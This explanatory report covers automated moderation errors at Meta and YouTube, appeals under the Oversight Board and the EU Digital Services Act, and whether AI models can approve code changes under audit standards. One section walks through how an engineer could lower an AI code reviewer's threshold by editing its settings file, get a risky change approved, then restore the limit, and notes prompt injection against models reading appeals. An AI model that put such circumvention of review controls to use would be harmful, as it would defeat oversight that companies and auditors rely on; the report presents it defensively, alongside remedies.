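In September 2020, during protests over a police killing in Colombia, a Facebook user posted a cartoon version of the national police crest in which three officers beat a person on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed it. The user appealed to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. The board's rulings on individual posts bind the company.

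The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes how Meta's software deleted copies of a cartoon across Facebook. Meta keeps banks of images that human reviewers have judged to break its rules. The software reduces each image to a hash, a string of data that identifies it, and looks for matches among users' new and old posts. Depending on the bank, it then deletes a matching post, adds a warning or leaves it alone. A reviewer had mistakenly put the cartoon in a bank for criminal organisations, and the software deleted posts that matched images in that bank.

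As a safeguard against this, two reviewers are supposed to agree before an image goes into a bank of this kind. Either two people made the same mistake or the rule didn't work as Meta described it. Once the cartoon was in the bank, the software could delete other copies without anyone having to judge it again. The software checks only whether images match, not whether they belong in the bank, so one decision led to many removals.

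Of the 215 people who appealed, 210 (98%) won. The user in the Board's case was apparently one of the five who lost, because Meta dropped its original reason and decided, also wrongly, that the cartoon broke its rule against inciting violence. The 210 successful appeals didn't get the image out of the bank. Meta's engineers had received an alert about them around the time of the removal, but nobody had acted on it a month later, when the Board took up the case.

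Meta gave the Board the total number of removals but barred it from publishing the figure, arguing that it wouldn't accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. Outsiders therefore know how many people appealed but can't calculate what share of those who could have appealed did so.

Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, which includes the company's response, says that more teams would probably adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which stops enforcement against an image after a few successful appeals until someone has reviewed it again. This is sensible because it treats a successful appeal as evidence against the entry in the bank, not only against one removal. Here it could have stopped the deletions long before the 210th successful appeal. Meta declined to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that a later stage may correct an earlier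 stage's mistake. That argument is less persuasive here because no later stage corrected this mistake.

### YouTube's stricter software in 2020

YouTube normally uses software to flag videos and people to judge most of them. Before the pandemic, its reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter. When Covid-19 sent many reviewers home, the company could either remove only what the remaining staff could check or let the software remove far more by itself.

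YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose the software because it put protecting viewers first, though it knew some acceptable videos would be taken down. The company accepted the most errors on violent extremism and child safety, where a video left up could do the most harm. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 in the first quarter of 2020 to 921,000 in the second, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

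The table combines TheWrap's count of reinstated videos with totals from the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. The last column covers a later quarter and uses figures that Google had published in its *Transparency Report* by March 2025.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 | Later quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | About 6 million | Over 11 million | 9,456,987 |
| Removals appealed | 165,941 | 325,439 | 482,453 |
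| Videos reinstated | About 41,000 | 161,000 | 72,301 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% | 15% |
| Reinstated videos as a share of all removals | 0.7% | Under 1.5% | 0.8% |

The jump from 25% to 50% is fairly good evidence that the software made more mistakes without people checking it. It probably doesn't come from a sudden change in who was appealing, because the share of removals that creators appealed stayed just under 3%. But YouTube also put more staff on appeals, and they may have been more generous because they knew the software was less accurate.

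YouTube also reduced the harm from each mistake by generally not issuing strikes (penalties that count towards closing a channel) for videos removed without human review, unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. An automated removal would therefore rarely lead to a creator losing a channel. People still handle appeals, and Google says each one goes to a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision.

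### The bans of 2025 and 2026 at Meta

From spring 2025, users in many countries complained that Meta had wrongly closed their Facebook and Instagram accounts. By August, over 500 had contacted the BBC and more than 36,000 people had signed a petition. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes a Dutch shop owner who lost the Instagram profile she had spent five years building, and a man with advanced lung cancer whom Meta shut out of his patient support groups for 12 days.

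Many users said Meta had accused them of child sexual exploitation, and some feared the police would come. For violations this serious, Meta can close an account after a single post, without the usual warnings. It didn't tell the users the BBC interviewed which post had led to the ban. A 21-year-old in Texas could only guess that the software had misread a photo of her and a friend of the same age in bikini tops. Meta restored her account about seven hours after the BBC asked about it.

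Meta has good reason to be strict about child abuse. In July 2025, it said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and images relating to children. But Meta gave its heaviest penalty to users facing its most serious accusation, whereas in 2020 YouTube withheld most penalties in the categories where it expected more mistakes.

In June 2025 Meta acknowledged a technical fault that had affected some Facebook Groups, but denied a wider problem on Facebook or Instagram. It conceded more in South Korea, where it admitted that some user accounts had been "excessively suspended", according to The Asia Business Daily's *My Post Is Pornography?*. Moon (2025), in *Meta faces backlash in South Korea over mysterious account bans*, reported that Meta's Korean office had acknowledged a technical error. The country's media regulator opened an investigation in February 2026, according to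 Bernama's *S.Korea Media Watchdog Launches Probe On Instagram's Deactivation Of Accounts* (2026).

A change in the rules might explain a few of the bans. *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts* (Schneider, 2025) reports that from July 2025 Meta's guidelines allowed it to close an account for liking or saving child abuse content. The earlier guidelines had mentioned only restrictions on some features. But many people lost their accounts in April, May and June, so the new wording can't explain those bans unless Meta enforced it before publishing it.

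*Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (The Next Web, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of further cases, published in July 2026. A couple who teach English from Portugal had nearly a million followers when Meta flagged their accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. A week after they appealed, Meta rejected the appeal and told them they could not ask for another review. The organiser of JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but got her accounts back only after the newspaper intervened. The petition had by then passed 60,000 signatures.

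### What is known about AI's part

Some of the bans were wrong, since Meta restored the accounts and in several cases apologised. These cases don't show how common wrongful bans are, because reporters choose to cover people who seem innocent. A company might also restore an account it still has doubts about to avoid bad publicity.

It's less certain that AI made the decisions. Users mostly infer this from the speed and vagueness of Meta's replies. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026) retells how a woman in Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile in September 2026. Within minutes of her appeal, Meta told her that the case was closed. She then paid for Meta Verified, a subscription that promises extra support, but a chatbot closed that ticket too. SmarterArticles adds that nobody outside Meta knows why she lost the account.

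A refusal within minutes suggests software, although a person shown a single flagged image could also decide in seconds. The speed doesn't show what kind of software it was, because a user whose holiday photo matched a wrong entry in an image bank would have the same experience as one whose photo a language model misjudged.

The best evidence comes from Meta, whose spokesman Daniel Roberts said that older tools had banned all five of the accounts the New York Times asked about. This was a fair defence of the newer models, but it also confirms that automated tools played a part in those bans. It does not show who or what judged the appeals. Meta has promised that people would keep a "key role" in appeals against account bans, but it could keep that promise while people read only a small share of the appeals.

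One of the BBC's cases shows that a human check can fail too. Instagram banned a former teacher in London in May 2025 for alleged child exploitation. The BBC understands that a human moderator then reviewed the case and agreed with the ban. In July Instagram restored the account and told him he had done nothing wrong. It banned him again hours after the BBC asked about his experience.

*Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, calls AI the "likely" cause. The entry's text is AI-generated and relies on a news article. It repeats the users' inference without adding evidence, so it does not independently confirm that AI was responsible.

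Meta can take time to identify which system acted against an account. On 17 October 2026 it suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* that a Meta spokesman first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said that network security software had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in rapid bursts, which would mean that no model had judged the coalition's posts.

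### Checking the 13% and 10% figures

Meta's main answer to its critics is that its newer tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. Both figures come from Meta's own tests since March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. By June, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people. Meta wants to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year.

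Language models could plausibly improve moderation because they handle satire and new slang better than older classifiers, which often misjudged both. In March, Meta said its newer systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

But the figures of 13% and 10% don't show whether fewer innocent people lose their posts. Suppose staff review 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 break the rules. They catch 800, miss 200 and wrongly remove another 200, so they make 400 mistakes. A model that catches 10% more violations catches 880 and misses 120. If it makes 13% fewer mistakes in total, it makes 348, so 228 must be wrongful removals. That's 14% more than the staff made, even though both of Meta's figures are correct. Meta may instead mean that wrongful removals alone fell by 13%, which would answer this objection.

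To check the claimed 13% reduction in errors, outsiders would need separate rates for missed violations and wrongful removals, with account bans counted apart from decisions on single posts. They would also need the starting error rate. If staff were wrong in 10% of their removals, the models would still be wrong in 8.7%. The test cases would have to be a random sample of real cases in many languages, not only the kinds Meta has already handed to the models.

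Testing the models also requires someone to decide which answers are correct. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If Meta also grades the models against such decisions, a model that has learned the reviewers' recurring mistakes will be marked correct when it repeats them. In a fairer test, an outside auditor would choose the sample of cases, and experienced reviewers would judge them without seeing what the model or the staff had decided.

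Some Meta employees share these doubts. According to heise online, they complained that the company was moving too fast and measuring too little, and that the models had blocked or hidden harmless posts. Meta rejects the criticism. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also announces plans to use AI to help estimate how much rule-breaking content remains on its platforms. That could make the estimates cheaper and more frequent. But if the model used for measurement misses some of the same violations as the model used for moderation, the estimates will not count them.

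### The Oversight Board's first decision on an account ban

The Oversight Board issued its first decision on an account ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), on 4 June. Meta had permanently closed an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers and asked the Board to review the ban. The Board's earlier rulings were about posts.

The Oversight Board upheld Meta's ban on the account. Two of the account's posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face, and the Board considered them credible threats to her life. Internal experts at Meta had decided on the ban, so the Board was not reviewing a ban imposed by AI, and it did not find that AI had wrongly banned anyone.

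The Board's criticism was about how Meta handles bans in general. More than 750 people sent comments, most of them about their own lost accounts. They described refusals within moments, reasons they couldn't understand and appeals that didn't work. Commenters also complained that Meta Verified gave suspended users poor service. Notebookcheck's *Instagram* (2026) treats this as a finding of the Board, but the Board was summarising the comments and called many of them anecdotal.

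The Board found that Meta spreads its rules on bans over several pages, which contradict each other. A user may face a 30-day restriction after five strikes according to one page and after ten according to another. The Board also found that Meta doesn't publish all the penalties it uses on Instagram. Meta told the Board that it never temporarily suspends Instagram accounts for breaking the rules and only stops them from broadcasting live. Many people don't use that feature, and accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers don't have it. The banned account had received this penalty ten times. The next step was permanent closure, and the Board wanted a penalty in between, such as a period in which the owner can read but not post.

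The Board also faulted Meta for leaving the threats up. The journalist got a review only because she knew people at Meta, and even then Meta removed a different post in the first review and missed both threats. A platform can therefore make false approvals and false rejections at the same time, and better reviews could reduce both.

For appeals, the Board proposed that owners be able to explain in writing why a ban is wrong, keep access to Meta's reasons after losing the account, and learn what part automation played. It also wanted Meta to prioritize human review in edge cases, especially where a single violation leads to a ban. Because the case was a pilot, these are principles rather than formal recommendations, and Meta doesn't have to follow them. Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook's AI* (2026) reported in July that Meta had said it would respond in two months.

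Meta can arrange quick human review under enough pressure. In October 2026, Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat both presidential candidates equally after President Lula's campaign accused the company of restricting his accounts. Meta blamed technical errors and denied favouring either side. Wallace reports that Meta told the court a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours.

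### How an appeal repeats the first mistake

The Board wrote that appeals are not effective if they "run the same decision through the same automated process". For example, suppose a model wrongly closes 100 accounts and every owner appeals. A separate reviewer whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, and who wrongly upholds one ban in ten, would restore 90 of them. If the same model reviews the same posts again, it will mostly reach the same conclusion, and might reverse only decisions that were borderline the first time. If 20 of the cases were borderline and the model reversed half of them, 10 owners would get their accounts back.

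A different model might do better, but Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies share many errors. Training creates another link between the ban and the appeal. If tired reviewers used to uphold bans without looking closely, a model trained on their decisions will learn to uphold bans, even if it never sees the first model's verdict.

New information can help even if the model is the same. In the case of the hacked JuneteenthNY accounts, the software may have been right that they contained forbidden material and wrong only about who had put it there. A reviewer, human or AI, who only rereads the posts will find the same material and uphold the ban, but one who also sees that the password changed and that someone logged in from another country has a reason to decide differently. This is why the Board's request for written explanations is important, and why the Board did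 not object to AI in appeals as such. It expected AI to make reviews more accurate and thorough if the model considers the owner's explanation.

Spammers and abusers can submit written explanations too, and a model that reads them is vulnerable to prompt injection and lies. Login records are harder to fake, though the Instagram takeovers showed that a thief can fake a location.

### Why the overturn rate isn't the error rate

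The overturn rate is the share of appeals that succeed. It covers only people who appeal, and they aren't typical. Someone who knows they posted spam usually won't appeal. Someone with a valuable account will try hard to get it back, while someone who has lost a rarely used one may just open another. The overturn rate therefore doesn't measure how often a platform is wrong, though people often quote it as if it did.

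In the table below, a platform has closed 10,000 accounts, 1,000 of them wrongly, so 10% of its bans were mistakes. Of the 9,000 owners it banned correctly, 450 (5%) appeal, and all of them lose.

| Situation | Wrongly banned owners who appeal | Accounts restored | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the wrongly banned owners appeal, and all of them win | 500 | 500 | 53% |
| Only a tenth of them appeal, and all of them win | 100 | 100 | 18% |
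| Half of them appeal, but the appeal repeats 80% of the mistakes | 500 | 100 | 11% |

The error rate is 10% in every case, but the overturn rate ranges from 11% to 53% and is lowest where the appeals process is least effective. A platform that judged itself by its overturn rate could therefore appear to improve by making appeals less effective. If the rate falls after a company automates its appeals, the company may be making fewer mistakes, or its appeals may be catching fewer of them.

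YouTube's 50% reinstatement rate in 2020 has the same limits because it covers only appealed removals. The 161,000 reinstated videos were a little under 1.5% of the 11 million removed, which is the minimum error rate if the reviewers decided those appeals correctly. The true rate was probably higher, because some creators with good grounds didn't appeal, but the figures don't show how much higher.

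A platform can estimate its error rate properly by reviewing a random sample of all its removals, including those nobody appealed. Meta seems to do something like this, but its descriptions of the results are easy to misread. In January 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, at a time when Meta was removing millions of pieces of content a day. SmarterArticles notes that Meta later reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about 50% from the last quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025.

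In its integrity report of March 2026, Meta gave a much smaller number, saying it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Kaplan's figure was a share of removals, while this one is a share of everything posted, most of which nobody ever considered removing. The two figures are compatible. If Meta removed two million items a day and got 15% of them wrong, it would make 27 million mistakes in 90 days, or about 0.014% of 200 billion items.

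The report also mentions a bug that more than doubled false positives for what Meta calls a very brief period in late 2025, but it doesn't give the number of people affected. The 0.1% figure covers only content, so it doesn't measure how often Meta closes accounts by mistake.

### Appeals under EU law

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires larger platforms to let users appeal moderation decisions and bars them from deciding those appeals by software alone. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million.

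Fifty million is a large number of corrections, and many of those users would have had little recourse without a complaint system. But this is another overturn rate, and it combines many companies and every kind of decision, from closing an account to showing a post to fewer people. A platform that lets software remove posts freely and corrects mistakes only when somebody complains also adds to the total.

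A user who loses the internal appeal can go to a certified dispute body outside the company. The platform pays most of the cost, but the body's decision isn't binding. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* compares two of these bodies. User Rights, in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the cases it concluded. Appeals Centre Europe, in Dublin, decided for the user in 59% of the roughly 3,000 cases in which it could review the content. Both figures cover people who pursued their case after at least one refusal. The two bodies also receive different cases, so the higher rate at User Rights doesn't show that it is more lenient.

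Appeals Centre Europe made over 7,000 other decisions without seeing the content because the platform hadn't supplied it. In such cases, it decides for the user by default. Including these defaults, users won nearly 88% of its decisions, but most of those wins show only that a platform didn't cooperate. Its first report had the same problem. It overturned platforms in more than three-quarters of its decisions, but the Irish broadcaster RTÉ noted that about two-thirds of those overturns were defaults, so only about a quarter of all decisions were real disagreements with the platform.

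The centre received 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, and RTÉ reports that it received nine times as many eligible disputes in the last month of that period as in the first. The rise could be due to more mistakes by platforms or to publicity for a service that few people had heard of. Germany's regulator received over 2,000 complaints about platforms in 2025, according to Notebookcheck. The most common complaint was that a platform had restricted an account, a post or a service without properly explaining why.

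Account bans were the biggest issue brought to Appeals Centre Europe that year, MyJoyOnline reports, but the figures on them are the weakest. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says that in the vast majority of suspension cases, platforms are "unable or unwilling" to supply the content the centre needs for an independent review. They may sometimes have a good reason, since a company can hardly send suspected child abuse images to a private dispute body. Because this content is missing, the 59% comes mostly from disputes over other decisions, such as the removal of single posts. A person whom Meta wrongly accuses of child exploitation can win by default without anyone at the centre seeing the evidence, and Meta can still keep the account closed.

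## Can an AI be the second party? Audit standards, platform settings and law

Companies that let a model approve code have to justify it to auditors, but most software audit standards don't require the approver to be a person. Platforms that let software close accounts have to follow EU law, which requires human involvement in moderation, mainly when a user appeals.

| Rule on code changes | Who follows it | Must the approver be a person? | Must the approver differ from the author? |
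|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, criterion CC8.1 | Companies that hold other businesses' data | No | Not in the criterion, but in guidance since 2022 |
| PCI DSS, requirement 6.2.3.1 | Companies that handle card payments | Only if the review is manual | Yes, if the review is manual |
| NIST SP 800-53, control AC-5 | US federal agencies and many contractors | Not explicitly | Yes, for duties the organisation chooses |
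| Financial reporting controls | Companies listed in the US | No | Usually, unless another control makes up for it |
| SLSA Source, Level 4 | Software producers that volunteer | Yes, two people | Yes |

### SOC 2 and the approval of changes

A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion on how a company protects the data it holds for customers, who often ask for one before they buy. The criteria come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' (AICPA) *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). The criterion for changes, CC8.1, requires a company to authorise, document, test and approve its changes, among other steps, but doesn't mention code review or a second party. The document lists "points of focus" under CC8.1, such as having a process to approve changes before they go live, but auditors don't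 have to assess every one.

The AICPA revised the points of focus in October 2022. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, a guide from an audit firm, says they now stress separation of duties, so that no one can approve or test their own work. The criteria themselves didn't change (EY, 2022), so the firm overstates the revisions when it calls them new requirements. Still, a company whose engineers approved their own code would struggle to satisfy an auditor. The AICPA's definition of security already included preventing people from bypassing separation of duties.

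A model that approves code a person wrote fits this guidance, since the model isn't the author. The guidance is harder to apply when an agent wrote the code. If one Claude session writes a change and another approves it, the AICPA's criteria don't settle whether the "party" is the session, the model or the engineer who started both.

A company's own promises can be stricter than CC8.1. The criterion requires changes to meet the company's objectives, which in a SOC 2 audit include its commitments to customers in contracts and public statements. A company that has told customers a second engineer reads every change would have to withdraw that promise before letting a model approve any change.

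### Card payments

Under requirement 6.2.3.1 of PCI DSS 4.0.1, the payment card industry's security standard, someone other than the author, with knowledge of secure coding, must review each change, and management must approve it before release (text reproduced by WithPCI). According to The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1*, "management" can be anyone formally responsible for releases who is neither the author nor the reviewer. A manual review therefore involves three people.

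But this applies only if the company reviews code manually. A note to the parent requirement, also reproduced by WithPCI, allows manual reviews, automated reviews or a mixture. A company could therefore replace three people with an author and a model and fall outside 6.2.3.1, which is odd for a rule about independence. When the industry wrote the rule, "automated" mostly meant scanners that look for known kinds of flaw, which no one would have considered a second reviewer.

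Requirement 6.5.1 narrows the gap because it separately requires documented approval by authorised parties for every change to a live system. It doesn't define those parties as people, so the company and its assessor have to agree on whether a model can be one. SecurityMetrics' *Code Reviews*, a security firm's guide updated in November 2026, is stricter than the wording of 6.2.3.1. It accepts automatic review but calls for someone other than the author to carry it out. It cites the rule by an older number, so it may be describing an earlier version of the standard.

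### Federal systems

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogues controls for federal systems in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Control AC-5 requires an organisation to identify which duties of individuals need separating and to set access permissions accordingly. Its discussion section recommends dividing functions among "different individuals or roles". NIST updated the catalogue in August 2025 without changing AC-5.

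Agencies apply AC-5 to code review, although the control doesn't mention it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the US government's property and purchasing, lists secure branching and merging under AC-5 in its 2022 instruction *DevSecOps Model Separation of Duties*.

The phrase "or roles" in AC-5 leaves room for an AI reviewer with its own account and permissions. But the control's stated purpose, which is a better guide than that phrase, is to make it harder for someone to abuse their access without an accomplice. Unlike a colleague, a model can't be bribed, but an author who can instruct or reconfigure it doesn't need an accomplice. Organisations that want a stricter rule can add CM-5(4), an optional control from the same catalogue, which requires two qualified individuals to approve and implement a change.

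### Financial reporting

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers of US-listed companies to assess their companies' controls over financial reporting, and at larger companies an outside auditor must assess them too. The act doesn't mention code review, but auditors examine how a company changes the software behind its accounts, because a programmer who can change an invoicing system without anyone else's involvement can also alter the invoices.

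Most companies assess these controls against the COSO framework, which recommends separating incompatible duties and, where that isn't practical, using an alternative control. In principle, an AI reviewer could serve as either the second party or the alternative control. As a precaution, Meta keeps code covered by the act out of RADAR.

The way auditors test software also suits AI reviewers poorly. Under AS 2201, the US auditing standard for these controls, an auditor who has tested a fully automated control can rely on that test in later years if the control hasn't changed and access to it is well managed. This works for a program that rejects any payment above a limit, because it will reject the same payment next year. But a language model can give different verdicts on the same item from one run to the next, as Claude Code's classifier did when researchers repeated their test. An auditor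 would need to test an AI reviewer more the way they would test a clerk, with many examples and more than once.

### The standard that requires two people

SLSA is a voluntary framework for showing that nobody has tampered with software on its way to users. SLSA's *Source* sets out four levels of assurance for source code. At Level 4, two "trusted persons", whom the standard defines as humans, must agree to every change to a protected branch. They can be the submitter and a reviewer, or two reviewers. If an agent submits the change under its own account, two people must review it.

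SLSA lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from a policy. A trusted robot is a program that the organisation has authorised for explicitly defined tasks. Examples are Dependabot, which proposes updates to the outside components a project uses, and bots that move code between repositories.

A company would strain this exemption by applying it to an AI reviewer, because it covers contributions from robots, whereas an AI reviewer usually approves contributions from people or other agents. SLSA also requires that nobody can unilaterally influence a trusted robot's identity or code. Copilot reads its review instructions from the branch under review, so whoever wrote a change can influence Copilot's verdict without touching its code. Copilot arguably still meets the condition as worded, but not its purpose.

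A company that relies on AI approval can still claim Level 3, which requires it to enforce its own rules consistently and publish evidence that it does. It can also attach its own label to each version of the code, for example to show that a model approved the latest change. Customers could then decide whether that was enough.

### What the platforms leave to the customer

In 2025 GitHub described the pull request as a social contract under which "nothing ships until a person is willing to own it". But a person can own a change that no one else has checked, and GitHub now allows this when an administrator lets Copilot give the only required approval.

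GitHub's stricter rule for code from Copilot's coding agent requires approval from someone other than the requester. Even if the approver is a person, the requester may never have read the change. SLSA's Level 4 would require both of them to review it.

A supplier's cautious default doesn't bind its customers either. Anthropic's Code Review service returns a neutral result, but customers can build an approver from Anthropic's other tools. Mirage's *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included* describes how a software company did so. Claude reads each low-risk change and recommends approving it or asking for revisions. A separate program turns the recommendation into a formal GitHub review from a dedicated bot account. The program requests changes unless the recommendation is a clear approval.

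Mirage added the second step because of its audit. It wanted GitHub to record the approval as a review instead of a comment. The model's judgment is the same in either form, but only a formal review can satisfy the merge rule and leave the evidence an auditor looks for.

### The case that Vercel and Intercom make

Phamous and colleagues, one of whom runs compliance at Vercel, argue that audit frameworks require a well-defined process for managing changes but don't specifically require a colleague to read the changes. This is a correct reading of CC8.1. They add that AI approval improved Vercel's records, because every pull request now has a written risk assessment, whereas many human approvals used to be just a click. Vercel also tracks reverts, rollbacks and the classifier's accuracy every week, which it hadn't done for compulsory human review.

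Intercom brought in its auditor, Schellman, before expanding AI approval. The company keeps the review comments, the approval, the test results and a record of the merge, and labels each change that the AI approved. It argues that an auditor sees the same evidence whether a person or the AI approved the change. Intercom says it worked with Schellman to confirm that this evidence meets SOC 2, HIPAA (the US law on health data), the information security standard ISO 27001 and several other frameworks, but it does not name PCI DSS among them.

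Mirage reached a similar arrangement with its own auditor, Richey May. These agreements are evidence that AI approval can pass an audit, but the companies are reporting their auditors' views, and each audit covers one company's controls, so another auditor could decide differently. In 2026 RK, in *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, was still asking other customers of the compliance software company Vanta whether anyone had passed an audit this way. RK worried, among other things, that Vanta's automatic test for pull request approvals would keep flagging AI-approved merges as failures.

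The profession also has doubts about the quality of some SOC 2 audits. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that from June 2026 the AICPA planned closer contact with the reviewers who inspect firms that perform these audits. It planned to send them materials including an article on how promises of "fast and easy" reports threaten the reports' credibility. A clean SOC 2 report is therefore weaker evidence than it may appear, though this is no reason to doubt Schellman or Richey May in particular.

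### What an approval record can prove

Suppose an auditor picks 25 merged changes and finds that each has passing tests and an approval dated before the merge. A program that approved every change without reading it would have produced the same records, so the auditor can't tell from them whether the control works. To find out, the auditor would have to submit known bad changes and see whether the reviewer rejects them.

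Vercel and Intercom could fairly reply that auditors have for years accepted a colleague's click on "approve" with no better evidence. An AI reviewer's written reasons give an auditor more information than a click does, though they can be well written and still be wrong.

The click did show that a person with a separate login had the chance to refuse. An author can pressure a colleague or pick a lenient one, but can't directly change the standard the colleague applies, as they may be able to do with an AI reviewer. "The 'who' may change" is therefore the weak part of Intercom's argument, unless the company can also show that the new reviewer is outside the author's control.

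### When the author can change the reviewer

An AI reviewer might approve any change with a risk score below 20 out of 100. If an engineer's change to the refund code scores 35, it needs a colleague's approval. But the limit is stored in a settings file in the same repository. Changing one number there looks trivial, so the reviewer would score the edit at 5 and approve it.

The engineer raises the limit to 40, and the reviewer approves. The refund change now passes. The engineer then puts the limit back to 20, which the reviewer also approves. The records show three changes, each with an author, passing tests and an approval. One person made every decision, yet the company has apparently authorised, documented, tested and approved everything as CC8.1 requires.

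An honest team is more likely to leave the reviewer's limit relaxed by accident. If the reviewer keeps blocking harmless changes before a deadline, someone may relax the limit for an afternoon and forget to restore it. This has the same effect on later changes as leaving it relaxed on purpose.

The remedy is to give the reviewer's configuration a separate owner. Someone other than the author, preferably from a team that isn't waiting for the reviewer's approvals, has to approve any change to it, and the AI reviewer can't supply that approval. The configuration includes the prompt, the risk limit, the list of sensitive files, the choice of model, and the pipeline job that runs the reviewer and holds its credentials. An author who can edit that job could make it report an approval, even without being able to edit the prompt.

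In the example, the first change would then have gone to a person, who would have asked why refunds needed a higher limit. The reviewer must also load its settings from the protected branch, because otherwise an author can alter them in the pull request under review. It should record which version of the settings produced each verdict, so that an auditor could see that the refund change passed under a limit of 40 that lasted an hour.

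Existing standards support this arrangement, though none was written for AI reviewers. CC8.1 covers changes to procedures as well as software, and one of its points of focus is a process for choosing configuration settings. NIST recommends limiting who can change the settings of security services. Under AC-5, people who administer access shouldn't also administer audit functions, so whoever owns the reviewer shouldn't be able to edit its logs.

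Mirage follows much of this advice. It sorts changes by which files they touch, using a fixed list that includes the sorting rules and every pipeline definition. Changing what counts as high-risk therefore requires approval from a person who isn't the author. Intercom requires a colleague's approval for changes to its reviewer's prompts, and Rewind sends changes to its approval process to a person. Phamous and colleagues don't explain who may edit Vercel's classifier, a surprising omission from an otherwise detailed compliance case.

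Authors can also influence a reviewer without changing its settings. Intercom's engineers mark their AI reviewer's comments as helpful or unhelpful, and the company uses those marks to refine the reviewer's guidance. This probably improves the reviewer on the whole but, like Vercel's link for reporting mistakes, it could slowly make the reviewer more lenient. The configuration's owner needs to check what the feedback is changing and test the new version on code changes known to be bad before adopting it.

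The supplier of the model can change the reviewer too. If a company's settings refer to a model by a general name, an update may replace that model without a pull request. The company can avoid this by naming an exact version and requiring approval to switch to another. SOC 2 already calls for companies to assess supplier risks periodically, but a yearly assessment may come months after a model changes.

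Separate ownership stops one person from controlling both sides of an approval. It does not reduce correlated errors, and it is hard to arrange in a very small company. If a company has two founders who are both administrators, the practical version may be to alert each founder whenever the other edits the reviewer.

### People who check afterwards, and people who return

Mirage has people review every AI-approved change each week, after it has merged. This is better than sampling, which can easily miss a rare bad change. But a faulty change can be live for days before anyone reads it, and the review could also become the rubber-stamping that AI approval was supposed to end. If a team merged 300 such changes a week and one engineer spent four hours reviewing them, each would get 48 seconds. That's enough time to notice that the AI approved a change to a payment file it should have sent to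 a person, but not enough to find a subtle bug.

Clear examples of companies that gave an AI the authority to approve changes and then withdrew it are hard to find. Homebrew restored human approval in 2021, but its earlier approver was a conventional program. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon, after a series of outages, would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed that AI-written code had caused the outages. The reported rule depended on the engineer's seniority and whether AI had helped write the change, so it isn't evidence that an AI approver had failed. It does suggest that a company can want more human review of AI-written code while others are removing it.

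### Human supervision of appeals under the DSA

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge, about decisions such as removing a post or closing an account. It applies to online platforms in the EU except those run by small companies. Paragraph 6 requires platforms to decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means.

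The paragraph bars a model from deciding a complaint alone, but it doesn't cover the original decision. A platform can let a model close an account with no human involvement, provided it tells the owner why and discloses that it used automation. Separate transparency rules require platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, including its possible error rate.

It's less clear how much the person has to do. "Supervision" could describe a manager who oversees a system that handles thousands of complaints. But the ban on deciding solely by automated means suggests that a person must contribute to each decision, which is the more natural reading if the user is to benefit. Neither phrase sets a minimum amount of attention. Spending one minute on each of the 165 million decisions that users have contested would take about 1,500 person-years. An industry this size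 can afford that, but a minute may be too short to do more than confirm the model's recommendation.

Enforcement has so far concerned a related part of Article 20. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that appeals on Facebook and Instagram didn't let users explain themselves or supply evidence. In 2026 the Oversight Board made much the same criticism of Meta's account bans. Such limits also weaken human review, because a reviewer who has only the information the model had has little basis for disagreeing with its decision.

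### Automated decisions under the GDPR

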